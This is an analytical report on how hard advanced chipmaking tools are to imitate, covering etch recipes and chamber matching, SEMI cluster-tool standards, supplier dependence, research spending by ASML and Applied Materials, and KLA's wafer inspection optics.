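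Richard Gottscho and Keren Kanarik of Lam Research, who wrote part of the roadmap, call this "perpendicular" etching. Ions that fall from above can't get underneath a sheet, so the etch has to rely on chemistry alone to remove one material and not the other, although the two are very similar. Oehrlein and colleagues cite a laboratory process with a selectivity of only 10:1 between silicon-germanium and silicon.

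A rough calculation shows why a selectivity of 10:1, meaning that the etch removes silicon-germanium ten times as fast as silicon, isn't enough. Suppose each silicon sheet is 50 nm wide and 5 nm thick, and the etch works inwards from both sides, removing 25 nm of silicon-germanium from each. The edges of the sheet are exposed the whole time, so they lose 2.5 nm from both the top and the underside and disappear. At 100:1 they lose 0.5 nm in total, which is still a tenth of the thickness.

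The fab must then coat every sheet, including its underside, with an insulator and a metal gate. Sputtered atoms can't reach the undersides, so the fab uses ALD. If the film is thinner underneath than on top, parts of the same transistor will behave differently.

### The moat argument

People who doubt that newcomers can catch up argue that the established toolmakers have a moat, a lasting advantage that money alone can't overcome. The argument has five premises:

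1. A competitor can buy or measure the hardware.
2. It can't read the recipes off the machine.
3. It can't see how to condition the chamber walls.
4. It can't see how to make one chamber match another.
5. It can't buy the years that the toolmaker has spent developing processes with fabs.

If all five are true, a company could build a perfect physical copy of a Lam etcher that no leading fab would want.

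The hardware in ordinary process tools is generally relatively easy to duplicate, since many of the parts come from outside suppliers. Tools for the hardest steps are more difficult. A deep-hole etcher needs power supplies that deliver over 10,000 volts without arcing, a platform that stays evenly cold under a hot plasma, and wall coatings that survive corrosive gas. Someone who takes the machine apart can measure a coating without learning how to make it. Agarwal and Kushner (2008), in *Seasoning of plasma etching reactors*, simulated an inductively coupled etcher and found that even fairly subtle changes in the coil's position significantly affected the chamber walls.

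#### Recipes

One argument for the importance of recipes is that the tools have many possible settings. Oehrlein and colleagues write that engineers develop most plasma etch processes by trial and error, because existing models need a lot of adjustment to match experiments before they can predict the result.

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues measured the cost of this search in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). They built a simulated etcher at Lam Research and asked players to find a recipe for a deep hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe a player tried cost a notional $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of working. The best player, an engineer with more than seven years' experience, succeeded for $105,000. Having an algorithm take over partway cut that cost by about half. Senior engineers spent roughly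 half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

These results support the premise less than they seem to. If a chip required 500 plasma recipes at $105,000 each, developing them would cost about $53 million, or perhaps twice that with junior engineers. A serious toolmaker or a government could afford this. The experiment also suggests that much of the know-how lies with engineers, and a competitor can hire them. China's EUV project hired former ASML engineers.

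But the game left out the slowest part of the work. It had one simulated chamber and none of the random variation of a real fab. Gottscho and Kanarik explain that engineers usually start with pieces about a fiftieth the size of a wafer, in reactors about a tenth the size of a production tool. Getting the same result on a full wafer can take more than a year for the most difficult applications. Engineers then have to repeat it on many wafers and in many chambers. A company that hires a senior engineer gets through this process faster but still has to do it.

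Fabs also develop many of their own recipes, so toolmakers don't own them all. Engineers at Macronix, a memory maker, used data from 25 wafers and an AI model to tune 33 settings for a deep-hole etch, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Standaert and Miller write that chipmakers treat the causes of certain defects, and the cures, as "closely guarded trade secrets". A fab in China that runs Lam etchers therefore has working recipes and can show a Chinese toolmaker what the finished hole should look like.

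The newcomer can't simply load those recipes into the new machine, because settings such as pressure and power depend on the equipment, as Masaru Hori and Makoto Sekine point out in the roadmap. The result on the wafer depends on how many ions and radicals arrive and with how much energy, and the same settings produce a different mixture in a different chamber. The old recipe gives the newcomer's engineers a good target and a sensible starting point, but they must work out the settings for the new machine themselves.

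#### Chamber walls

An etcher's behaviour changes as it runs. Material from the wafer sticks to the chamber walls, and the coated walls absorb more or fewer radicals, which changes how many reach the next wafer. Engineers call this seasoning. In Agarwal and Kushner's simulation of silicon etching, the etch slowed if the coating stopped at a single layer and sped up if it kept growing.

Fabs manage the problem by running sacrificial wafers to coat the walls, or by cleaning the chamber with a plasma between wafers. Both take up production time. According to the patent *Plasma chamber conditioning*, conditioning can account for a large share of maintenance downtime. Inspecting a new, clean machine doesn't reveal the right procedure.

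Newcomers can, however, learn from public research why chambers drift and how others have corrected it. At the University of Michigan, Klimecky, Grizzle and Terry measured how the walls of a Lam etcher changed the plasma, then built a control system that kept the plasma density constant. This eliminated the "first wafer effect", in which the first wafer through a chamber comes out differently from the rest. Braly, Vahedi and colleagues, a team from Lam, TSMC and the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented work tracing variation in silicon etching to the chamber walls. Slides from the 2024 Future of Memory and Storage conference show that treating new wall parts with a fluorine plasma reduces drift after they are installed. A newcomer still has to work out the procedure for its own wall materials and its customers' films, which takes many wafers.

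#### Chamber matching

A fab wants to send a wafer to any free chamber and get the same result. Even established toolmakers don't fully achieve this. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Embracing Chaos*, describe how fabs choose among the four chambers of a single etcher according to how well each is performing, and adjust the settings for each wafer. An imitator's chambers therefore need to match only closely enough for the fab's corrections to work.

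Knowledge of chamber matching is also available outside the toolmaker. Semiconductor Digest's *Instrumented wafers enable etch chamber matching* (2008) describes how the memory maker Qimonda put wafers with built-in sensors into its own etchers and found that differences in surface voltage correlated with differences in the width of the finished features. Tokyo Electron has patented a matching method, described in *Methods and systems for chamber matching and monitoring* (Shinagawa, 2019). Competitors can read how the method works, although the patent can stop them from using it.

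Scale is harder to copy. Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports more than 37,000 chambers connected to the company's monitoring software. A company with that many can detect rare faults and compare machines of different ages. A newcomer with 50 chambers will discover a one-in-a-thousand fault late, and probably at a customer's fab. This advantage shrinks as the newcomer sells more tools, so it protects established companies best against a rival that can't get its first large orders.

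#### Joint development

Toolmakers begin work on a new machine about two generations of chips ahead of current production, according to the Tokyo Electron engineers who contributed to the roadmap. They need to know which materials and shapes the fab will use, and the fab needs to know what the tools will be able to do. The etch also has to suit the steps before and after it. Standaert and Miller describe a mask film whose permitted thickness range was carried over from the previous generation. The share of working test wires varied strongly within that range, a problem no one could have found by studying the etcher. To fix it, the engineers had to tighten control of both the deposition and the etch.

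Applied Materials is building its business around working with chipmakers on new designs. Its new EPIC Center in Silicon Valley will bring them in earlier, so that its tools are part of a new chip design from the start. A competitor can hire someone who worked on such a project, but that person knows only one generation of the technology, and that knowledge goes out of date. Reverse engineering helps even less, because it can't begin until there is a finished product.

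The argument from joint development is therefore strongest at the leading edge and much weaker for older processes. A company making etchers for an older process has a fixed target. The transistor's shape is public, the materials are known, and anyone can buy the chip and cut it open. For the newest processes, the company needs a fab willing to share its plans, and it may find one. AMEC, which already supplied TSMC at 7 nm and 5 nm, reportedly now makes etchers for processes down to 3 nm, according to TrendForce's *China’s AMEC Reportedly Produces Some of the Most Advanced Etching Tools* (2026).

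## Do modular design and shared standards make process tools easier to copy?

What happens inside the process chamber is the hardest part of a process tool to copy. Much of the rest of the machine carries wafers in and out of that chamber, and a newcomer can buy many of those parts or build them to published standards. Around 1990, a group of small American toolmakers wanted any company's chamber to fit on any other company's tool, so that a newcomer could make only a chamber. That idea was never widely adopted, but toolmakers buy many of their parts from outside, which helps newcomers that are free to buy from the same suppliers.

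### How a cluster tool works

Wafers reach the tool in a sealed box called a FOUP (front-opening universal pod), which normally has 25 slots. The fab's transport system sets the box on a load port, which opens it. A robot lifts out a wafer and places it in a loadlock, a small chamber that is then pumped down to a vacuum. Chang's *Next generation 300mm wafer handling* describes this front end as the place where chipmakers connect a tool to the fab's transport system.

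A second robot works in the transfer chamber, a vacuum vessel at the centre of the tool. It takes the wafer from the loadlock and passes it through a valve into one of the surrounding process chambers. After processing, it moves the wafer to another chamber or sends it back out.

Langlois (1998), in *Capabilities and Vertical Disintegration in Process Technology*, traces this layout to the mid-1980s, when chipmakers treated most wafers in batches, in furnaces that could hold more than 100. Treating one wafer at a time gives more even results, but a single chamber doing this would have held up the whole line. Toolmakers therefore put several identical chambers around one robot. At four minutes per wafer, one chamber finishes 15 wafers an hour and four finish 60.

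The chambers can also do different jobs. A wafer might go from cleaning to etch to deposition without leaving the vacuum, so it doesn't oxidise between steps and the fab can skip some cleaning. If each of four chambers does a different four-minute step, the tool finishes only 15 wafers an hour, but each wafer has gone through all four steps. Applied Materials had shipped 800 to 900 of its Precision 5000 cluster tools by 1992, and about 40% of them worked this way.

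### What the standards cover

SEMI, the industry's trade association, publishes the standards that let tools from different companies work in the same fab. Among them, SEMI E47.1 partly specifies the FOUP, the box that carries wafers between tools. SEMI E62 covers the side of the tool that meets the FOUP, and E63 covers the joint between the load port, which opens the FOUP, and the rest of the tool. A toolmaker can therefore buy load ports from a specialist, and a fab can send the same FOUP to any tool.

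Other standards cover the messages between a tool and the fab's computers. SECS-II, which SEMI dates to the 1980s, defines the messages. GEM, or SEMI E30, defines how a tool must respond to them, so a toolmaker can write one interface that suits most customers. GEM300 covers delivering boxes of wafers, tracking each wafer and managing jobs. Chip fabs use it almost universally, according to Cimetrix's *GEM and GEM300 Adoption*. To start a job, the fab sends the tool a list of wafers and the name of a recipe. The fab and the toolmaker decide what the recipe contains.

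The joint between a process chamber and the transfer chamber matters most for the small toolmakers' idea. SEMI E21, first published in 1991, defines the plane where the two meet and the level at which the robot delivers the wafer. SEMI E22 defines the space inside the chamber that the robot's hand must be able to reach. In principle, a fab could use these standards to attach one company's chamber to another company's robot. Neither standard covers how well the chamber etches or deposits, and E21 states that "no requirements are imposed on the module content".

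### The contest over an open interface

Applied Materials launched the Precision 5000 in 1987 and kept the design closed. A central computer controlled all the chambers through a proprietary system, so a chamber built for the Precision 5000 could not be used on another company's tool. *Competition through Institutional Form* (Langlois, 2004) explains that none of Applied's smaller American rivals could on its own offer a tool with several kinds of chamber.

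In March 1989, representatives of 11 companies, including Lam Research and the deposition toolmaker Novellus, met at a motel in Fremont, California, to draft a common interface. They began with physical details such as the size of the opening for the wafer, its height above the floor and the reach of the robot arm. When the organisers asked which companies were robotics firms, nearly everyone raised a hand. Each company had had to develop its own wafer-handling robot, although many would rather have bought one.

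Applied Materials stayed away and proposed its Precision 5000 as the standard, pointing out that chipmakers already had about 300 of the machines. The smaller companies declined, and in September 1989 they moved their work into SEMI. Applied, a SEMI member, voted against the mechanical standard in June 1990. It argued that the robot's proposed size and reach would make tools less reliable, which the standard's supporters disputed.

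Applied had tried using other companies' chambers on its own tool, contracting with Peak Systems for a rapid heating chamber and with GaSonics for one that strips resist, but both arrangements broke down. Peak won a $420,000 judgment for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. The court agreed that Applied had been secretly developing its own heating chamber and using the contract to learn from Peak. By 2003 Applied had 45% of the market for rapid heating tools. A small company that makes only a chamber depends heavily on whoever controls the rest of the tool, one of the problems the open interface was meant to solve.

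Neither camp had won by 2003. Companies that followed the open standards sold more than $1.5 billion of cluster tools that year. As a group, they ranked second to Applied and ahead of Tokyo Electron in the middle steps of chipmaking, such as etch and deposition. But Novellus and Lam made over 80% of those sales, and Lam bought Novellus in 2012. The standards seem to have done more to help two established companies keep up with Applied than to bring in new competitors.

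### How modularity helps newcomers

Langlois (1998) argues that an open interface should make it easier to enter the industry. A company that wants to sell an etch chamber can buy the robot and factory software and put all its engineers to work on the chamber, so it can be much smaller than Applied and still compete. A fab can pick the best chamber for each step, and when it moves to a new generation of chips, it can replace some of the chambers and keep the robot. Standard parts should also become cheaper, because their makers can sell the same part to many customers.

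Toolmakers have turned to outside suppliers for parts of a tool, but not for whole chambers. Novellus told investors in 2003 that it designed, assembled and tested its own tools but outsourced the major subassemblies and relied on other companies for the latest robots, gas panels and computers. Lam went from 4,300 employees in 13 buildings in 2001 to about half as many employees in four buildings by 2004, as it handed manufacturing to suppliers.

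A newcomer can often buy from the same suppliers as established toolmakers. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment* lists MKS Instruments as a supplier of vacuum and gas delivery equipment, Advanced Energy as a supplier of power supplies for etch and deposition chambers, and Ultra Clean as a supplier of gas and chemical delivery. EUV is different because an imitator can't buy the mirrors or the laser from anyone.

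Fabs can also add a new company's tool without redesigning the line. Van der Meulen, Petraitis and Pannese (2008) report in *Tool-to-Tool Interface Standardization* that the box and load-port standards for 300 mm wafers cut costs, simplified tool design and led almost every fab to automate its deliveries. A new company's etcher that follows these standards will work with the transport system when it arrives, although it must still pass qualification.

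### Why fabs rarely mix chambers

Van der Meulen and colleagues also found that toolmakers had not widely adopted the standards for attaching chambers, including E21 and E22. Langlois had written four years earlier that most makers of cluster tools other than Applied followed the open standards "in whole or in part". Both can be true, since a company could adopt the communications standard and still use its own mechanical joint. The move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers also forced everyone to redesign that joint. (SEMI now lists E21 as inactive, but this proves little, because E47.1 and E62 are inactive too and SEMI still considers all three valid for use.)

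One reason not to mix chambers is reliability. When a wafer goes through several chambers in turn, a breakdown in one can stop the whole tool and leave the working chambers idle, so the tool's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its steps. In Langlois's example, a tool with six steps has a 90% chance of running for a given period without a failure only if each step has a 98.3% chance, because 0.983⁶ is about 0.9. If five of the chambers meet this figure but the sixth, from a newcomer, reaches only 90%, the figure for the whole tool falls to 83%.

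A fab that wants to try a new company's etcher has good reason to buy a complete machine, because a breakdown in the new chamber then stops only that machine. The new company therefore has to assemble and support a whole tool, even if it buys most of the parts.

When a tool combines chambers from several suppliers, the fab also needs to know who will fix the problem if wafers come out with defects. Langlois thought that system integrators might take on this responsibility by assembling other companies' chambers and guaranteeing the finished tool. One industry official suggested aerospace companies for this role. But by 2004 no independent integrators had emerged, and toolmakers such as Lam and Novellus, or large chipmakers such as IBM, did the work instead.

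CVC Products, of Rochester, New York, came close to being an integrator. In 1992 it announced a cluster tool with components from seven other companies. Two years later it could offer a tool for which it made everything except the robot and the chamber controllers. CVC evidently found it worthwhile to do more of the work itself as it learned more about the machine.

Langlois argues that a fab is a tightly integrated system whose tools need a lot of individual tuning. A company that controls the whole tool can change the robot, chamber and software together. In personal computers, by contrast, separate parts improved so quickly that machines assembled from them overtook closed designs. Cluster tools sell in far smaller numbers, so fewer companies work to improve each part.

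Market shares also suggest that the standards did little to open the industry to competition. In 2003, 12 years after SEMI first published E21, Applied, Tokyo Electron and Lam together had 92% of the etch market, and Applied and Novellus had 86% of the CVD market. Lin's figures for about 2021 use narrower categories but show markets at least as concentrated.

### Vacuum valves and other bought parts

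Some parts that toolmakers buy also come mainly from one company. The best-documented case is the vacuum valve, which seals one chamber from another. Before the standards, each tool had its own valve design, which suppliers made to order. The leading supplier was the Swiss company VAT. After a standard valve emerged, two American companies began to take business from VAT, and prices fell sharply. Langlois concluded in 1998 that valves were becoming a commodity.

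VAT still held around 70% of the market for semiconductor vacuum valves in 2025, according to VAT Group's *Group results*. That share alone adds about 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, so the valve market is at least as concentrated as dielectric etch. VAT's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were 30% of sales, which would be unusual for a company selling a commodity.

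The standard fixed the shape of the joint but not how cleanly the valve works, which is probably why valves didn't become a commodity. A valve opens and closes next to the wafer, where a single particle can ruin a chip. VAT attributes its position partly to its knowledge of particles and materials. It also develops parts with its customers, and in 2025 it won a record 150 contracts to supply new designs, about half of them for leading-edge uses. These contracts usually lead to sales two to five years later, so a rival valve maker has to compete for tools that aren't yet on the market.

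A dominant supplier may be willing to sell to newcomers, so its dominance doesn't necessarily keep them out. It becomes a problem when a government blocks the sale or the supplier can't keep up with demand. Südostschweiz's *VAT verdoppelt Auftragseingang* (2026) reports that VAT's orders doubled to 500 million Swiss francs in the second quarter of 2026, while its sales rose only 2.9%. By October, however, sales had reached a record, according to VAT Group's *VAT mit Rekordquartal bei Auftragseingang und Umsatz* (2026).

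A high market share does not always mean that a part is hard to make. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers in about 2021, but Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that companies in China, France and several other places also make them.

### China's imported parts

A tool counts as Chinese in China's localisation rate if a Chinese company made it, wherever the parts came from. A Naura deposition tool with Swiss valves would count in full, so the rising rate overstates how well China could manage if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it.

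Sales by the Swiss company VAT suggest that China depends substantially on imported valves. China accounted for 32% of VAT's sales in 2025, up from around 30% in 2024, and direct sales to Chinese customers grew by 24%. VAT attributes some of its growth to Chinese customers' "self-sufficiency efforts". These sales also include valves for display factories and other industries, so they don't show how many went into Chinese etch and deposition tools.

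Chinese companies are trying to make more of the parts themselves, and toolmakers and chipmakers are working with them on quality. On 24 November 2026, China released its first quality management standard for semiconductor equipment and components, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026). Naura led the more than 50 experts who spent three years on it. Participants included the chipmakers SMIC and ChangXin Memory, the toolmakers AMEC and Piotech, and the component suppliers Fortune Precision Equipment, Siasun Robot & Automation, and Inovance Technology.

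The new standard sets requirements for how companies design, buy, manufacture, deliver and service their products. Unlike SEMI's standards, it doesn't define joints or message formats. Naura's chairman, Zhao Jinrong, told Yicai that ordinary quality control methods suit mass production and are hard to apply to chipmaking equipment. The standard accounts for the industry's small batches, custom orders, and need for cleanliness and reliability.

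This could help with contamination, which SEMI's mechanical standards for the load port don't limit. A part can fit perfectly and still spoil wafers. If Chinese suppliers make more consistent valves and gas panels, Chinese toolmakers will also find it easier to match their chambers. But better quality management won't give a Chinese valve maker a design as good as VAT's, and the standard is too new to have had much effect.

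A Chinese etch company can buy much of what surrounds the chamber, which is one of its main advantages over anyone copying an EUV scanner. It would lose that advantage if foreign governments cut off these parts, but it would probably still have the easier task. Its engineers could put a Chinese valve or power supply into a working etcher and see whether the wafers come out the same, while China's EUV engineers don't yet have a production scanner of their own in which to test a new mirror.

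## How do the machines compare in parts, suppliers and research spending?

How far an imitator gets seems to depend more on whether it can buy or make a few exceptionally difficult parts than on the machine's part count, its price or its maker's research spending. An EUV scanner has over 100,000 parts and costs more than €200 million, and its maker spends billions of euros a year on research. People often quote figures like these to explain why nobody has copied it, but most of them are poor guides to how hard a machine is to copy.

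### The machines side by side

ASML's accounts allow rough estimates of what its machines cost. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts its 2025 sales of EUV systems at €11.6 billion, and ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, counts 48 of them. Four were High-NA scanners, a newer type whose optics take in light from a wider range of angles and so print finer features. These cost about €350 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*. That leaves €10.2 billion for 44 standard scanners, or about €232 million each. (Tom's Hardware gives around €170 million for a standard scanner, probably because it was writing about older models.)

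The same method gives average prices for ASML's other machines. ASML sold 279 DUV scanners for about €12 billion, or €43 million each. Its *Strategic report* counts 535 systems, 327 of them scanners, so the other 208 were metrology and inspection tools. These brought in €825 million, or about €4 million each. KLA makes different machines, so its prices may be very different.

Etch and deposition tools are harder to price this way. Applied Materials sold $7 billion of semiconductor equipment in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, but that total covers many kinds of machine. The best figure for annual sales of a single cluster tool dates from 1987 to 1992, when Applied shipped 800 to 900 of its Precision 5000, or roughly 170 a year.

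In the table, C marks a figure from company documents and E marks an estimate or press report. Cells without a reliable figure are blank.

| Machine | Average price | Parts | Direct suppliers | Sold per year | Time to assemble at the fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV scanner | €232 million (E) | Over 100,000 (E) | About 900 for all ASML products (C) | 44 (C) | |
| High-NA EUV scanner | €350 million (E) | | Same 900 (C) | 4 (C) | 5 to 6 months (E) |
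| DUV scanner | €43 million (E) | | Same 900 (C) | 279 (C) | |
| Etch or deposition cluster tool | | | | 170, for one model in 1987–92 (E) | |
| ASML metrology or inspection tool | €4 million (E) | | Same 900 (C) | 208 (C) | |

In March 2026, Patel put ASML's EUV output at about 70 scanners a year rather than 48, possibly because the company expected its EUV sales to rise sharply that year.

### Price, parts and assembly time

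A machine can be expensive because it is hard to build or because its maker has no competitors. The first reason seems to matter more for EUV scanners. ASML's gross margin on new systems was about 53% in 2025. Applied Materials reported a gross margin of 55% on semiconductor equipment in mid-2026, although it has competitors in most of its markets. The two companies' accounting differs slightly, and ASML's figure includes DUV systems. But if the lack of a rival in EUV let ASML charge far more than its costs, its margin should be well above Applied's.

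The part count comes from *The world's most complex machine* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, which adds that shipping one scanner takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks. A large number of parts alone doesn't make a machine hard to copy. A commenter on the forum Hacker News points out that a 32-gigabit memory chip has about 68 billion transistors and capacitors, yet isn't extremely complex, because most of it is the same thing repeated.

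Part counts also give a scanner's bolts and cables the same weight as its mirrors. An imitator could make all but ten of the 100,000 parts and still have no scanner if the missing ten included the six mirrors.

Assembly time is more informative, because engineers spend much of it getting the parts to work together. Tom's Hardware reports that a High-NA scanner arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, which would be 125 person-years of labour if all of them worked on it throughout. Intel received the first commercial one in December 2023 and had it assembled in just under five months, according to All About Industries' *State-of-the-art CMOS process technology High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*, but still had to calibrate it.

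These times are for some of the first machines of a new type, and later ones should take less time. ASML also sometimes delivers a machine sooner by leaving part of the final testing until it is at the customer's fab, which makes the installation longer even though the machine is no more complicated.

### What a supplier count can and can't tell us

About 80% of the bill of materials for ASML's products comes from other companies. Some 900 of them supply parts and modules. (ASML's total of 5,100 suppliers, which is sometimes quoted, includes about 4,200 that have nothing to do with its products.)

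Having more suppliers can make production more fragile or more resilient, depending on whether they make different parts or back each other up. Suppose a machine needs one part from each of 900 companies, and each company has a 99.9% chance of delivering on time. If delays are independent and there are no spare parts in stock, the chance that every part arrives on time is 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%. If the toolmaker adds a second, equally reliable supplier for every part, it has 1,800 suppliers, but a part is late only if both of its suppliers are late, which has a one-in-a-million chance. The chance that every part arrives on time then rises to 0.999999⁹⁰⁰, or about 99.9%.

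ASML buys many of its components from only one supplier each, and says EUV parts are so specialised that having several sources often makes no economic sense. Its most important supplier is Zeiss, the only source of its lenses and mirrors, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners ASML can make. ASML has 900 product suppliers, but says it would effectively be unable to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it.

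Suppliers have also affected how fast ASML can grow. In 2022 it was trying to go from 40 EUV systems a year to about 60. Hofman describes suppliers' capacity as a bigger difficulty than hiring staff or building cleanrooms, and quotes Sheila Leenders, the head of ASML's EUV factory, as saying that suppliers faced "the challenge of a lifetime". ASML recorded 44 EUV sales in 2024 and 48 in 2025, though changes in customers' orders could also explain why it stayed below 60.

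For a company trying to copy these machines, the number of suppliers matters less than whether those suppliers will sell to it. VAT dominates the market for vacuum valves but sells to Chinese customers. Zeiss has an exclusive arrangement with ASML, so even a company under no government restrictions cannot buy its mirrors.

### Research spending

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, 9% more than the €4.3 billion it spent in 2024. As a share of sales, this spending fell from 15.2% to 14.4%.

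Applied Materials can't have spent a much larger share of its sales on research than ASML. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Applied had sales of $9.1 billion, a gross margin of 50.4% and an operating margin of 34%. The difference between the margins, 16.4% of sales or about $1.5 billion, had to cover research, selling and administration. The equivalent figure for ASML in 2025 was 18.2%. At that rate, Applied would spend about $6 billion a year on these costs, compared with just under €6 billion for ASML. These figures are from different periods, and Applied's leave out some costs, but the two companies seem to spend similar amounts.

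Similar research intensity doesn't mean that etch and deposition tools are nearly as hard to develop as EUV scanners, because research intensity also depends on how well a company's products are selling. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). AiSeek's *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026) reports that the company forecasts sales of €44–45 billion for the whole year. If its research budget grows by another 9%, to about €5.1 billion, its research intensity will fall to around 11.5%, even though EUV scanners will be no easier to develop.

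The size of a research budget is also a poor guide to how hard a machine is to duplicate, because companies tend to spend more on research when they have more revenue. ASML's budget more than doubled after EUV had reached volume production, from €2 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025. KLA (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $4.14 billion. If it spent the same share of revenue on research as ASML did in 2025, its budget would be about $2.4 billion a year, roughly half of ASML's. The difference would reflect KLA's smaller revenue rather than how hard it is to inspect wafers.

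A toolmaker's research budget also leaves out work that other companies pay for. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to contribute to ASML's EUV research over five years. ASML's suppliers do much of the research on their own parts, although ASML sometimes has to fund it. In etch, fabs develop many of the recipes themselves. So ASML's and Applied's budgets both understate the research it took to get their machines working, and nobody outside the industry knows by how much.

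From 2019 to 2025, ASML spent about €23 billion on research across all its products. A large government could afford that, and an imitator could avoid some of ASML's failed approaches. Matching ASML's research staff of more than 16,000 would be harder. ASML says that engineers with the necessary expertise are scarce and rarely available from other industries, so it has to train its own.

### Spending per product line

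ASML concentrates its research on fewer kinds of machine than Applied Materials does, so with a similar budget it can spend much more on each kind. The size of the difference depends on what counts as a product line.

ASML's annual report describes about eight product lines: two types of EUV scanner, two broad groups of DUV scanner, two families of metrology and inspection tools, and two kinds of software. Dividing the company's €4.7 billion of research spending equally among them gives about €590 million each.

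Applied doesn't separate research from its other operating costs in these results. If it spent 3.9% of its sales on selling and administration, the same share as ASML, its research would cost about $4.6 billion a year. Its executives named eight lines of equipment: PVD, CVD, crystal growth, heat treatment, surface treatment, etch, polishing, and process control. Research spending would then average about $570 million per line, almost the same as for ASML.

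But Applied's lines are much broader. CVD alone includes different machines for different films, and Applied announced six new products in a single quarter. If it has 24 products, for example, it spends an average of about $190 million a year on research for each. ASML's standard EUV line is essentially one machine that the company keeps improving. EUV probably gets more than an equal share of ASML's research. If ASML divided its research budget in proportion to system sales, EUV would receive 47%, or about €1.1 billion a year for each of the two types of EUV scanner.

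On these assumptions, ASML spends nearly six times as much on research for an EUV scanner as Applied does for a typical product. The ratio isn't reliable, because it depends on guesses about how many products Applied has and how ASML divides its budget. But a single EUV scanner probably takes far more research than a single etch or deposition tool. A country that wants to replace Applied's whole range would still need to do about as much research as ASML.

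### Which measure best predicts imitation?

Of the measures in the table, price best indicates how hard a machine is to duplicate, at least for lithography. Only ASML sells EUV scanners, which cost €232 million each. DUV scanners cost €43 million each and have attracted more competition. ASML names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors, and a Chinese company began making immersion scanners in 2026.

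Price is a less reliable guide to how hard a machine is to copy outside lithography. ASML's metrology and inspection tools cost about a tenth as much as its DUV scanners, yet Yole Group lists metrology and inspection among the areas where Chinese suppliers lag.

A better measure is the number of essential parts that a newcomer can neither buy nor readily make. For an EUV scanner, these include at least the mirrors and the laser that drives the light source. For a DUV scanner, the lenses are the main obstacle, but Canon and Nikon build scanners without Zeiss lenses. An etch company can buy most of what surrounds the chamber. Chinese companies' progress matches this ranking, as they succeeded first with etchers and then with an immersion scanner, but not yet with a production EUV scanner.

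AMEC has developed 54 types of equipment, including 26 plasma etchers, in the 22 years since its founding in 2004, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). ASML took as long to get from the start of its EUV programme to the first commercial products. The comparison is crude, since some of the 54 are probably variants of one another and AMEC was entering markets where working machines already existed.

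The evidence for this measure is only moderately strong because it comes from a few kinds of machine and mostly from one country. The count also rises when export controls tighten, and it leaves out know-how that isn't contained in any part, such as recipes.

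## Why does KLA lead in wafer inspection, and can its lead be copied?

KLA leads in wafer inspection because it has spent decades combining bright light sources and precise optics with software that tells real defects from harmless differences. It also sells an unusually wide range of tools. Other companies have beaten it in individual types of tool, so a rival can copy parts of its lead, but nobody has come close to matching the whole range.

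The company goes back to the 1970s, when KLA Instruments began making machines that check masks. In 1997 it merged with Tencor, which made tools for measuring films and finding particles. (A later plan to combine KLA with Lam Research collapsed in 2016 over antitrust objections.)

Fabs have good reason to pay for inspection. *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (Castellano, 2026) puts the price of a 3 nm wafer from TSMC at about $21,760, so a ruined box of 25 wafers costs $544,000. If a faulty tool processes 60 wafers an hour and the next check is ten hours away, the fab could lose $13 million.

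### How an optical inspector works

A wafer carries many copies of the same chip, or die. An optical inspection tool lights the wafer, scans it with a fast camera and compares the image of each die with its neighbours. The software flags differences, such as a bright spot on one die that the dies on either side lack. This comparison can miss a fault in the mask, because the fault appears on every die, so the tool can also compare the wafer with the chip's design.

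Many of the differences an inspection tool finds don't matter. According to *Consideration of arrayed e-beam microcolumn based systems potentialities for wafer defects inspection* (2008), these nuisance defects can make up 90% of what it detects. The fab therefore sends the flagged locations to an electron-beam review tool, which takes a close-up of each one. The close-ups show whether there is a short between two wires, a missing piece of pattern or nothing important.

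Optical inspection tools collect light in two ways. In bright-field inspection, the lens collects the light that the wafer reflects directly. In dark-field inspection, it collects only scattered light, so a smooth surface looks black and a particle looks bright. Dark-field tools are usually faster and work well for particles, while bright-field tools are better at finding subtle faults in a dense pattern.

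The most important defects are often too small for either kind of tool to resolve. With a wavelength of 200 nm and a very good lens, two points less than about 110 nm apart blur together. The inspector can still detect a 20 nm defect, because the defect slightly changes the brightness of one spot in the image. For a particle much smaller than the wavelength, the amount of scattered light depends on the particle's diameter d and the wavelength λ:

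scattered light ∝ d⁶ / λ⁴

A 10 nm particle therefore scatters 1/64 as much light as a 20 nm particle. Halving the wavelength increases the scattered light 16-fold, so toolmakers want short wavelengths as well as bright sources.

KLA's most advanced bright-field tools use a broadband plasma source. A laser heats a small pocket of gas until it glows much more brightly than a lamp, at wavelengths from the deep ultraviolet to visible light. Engineers can then choose the wavelengths at which a particular defect stands out best from the films around it, and the best choice changes from layer to layer.

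More light also reduces noise. Light arrives as separate photons, so even a flawless wafer gives slightly different readings each time. The relative size of this variation falls with the square root of the number of photons, so four times as much light halves it. Small improvements matter because the tool takes so many readings. If each reading covers a 50 nm square, a 300 mm wafer takes about 28 trillion of them. If noise made one reading in a billion look like a defect, the tool would report around 28,000 defects on a perfect wafer.

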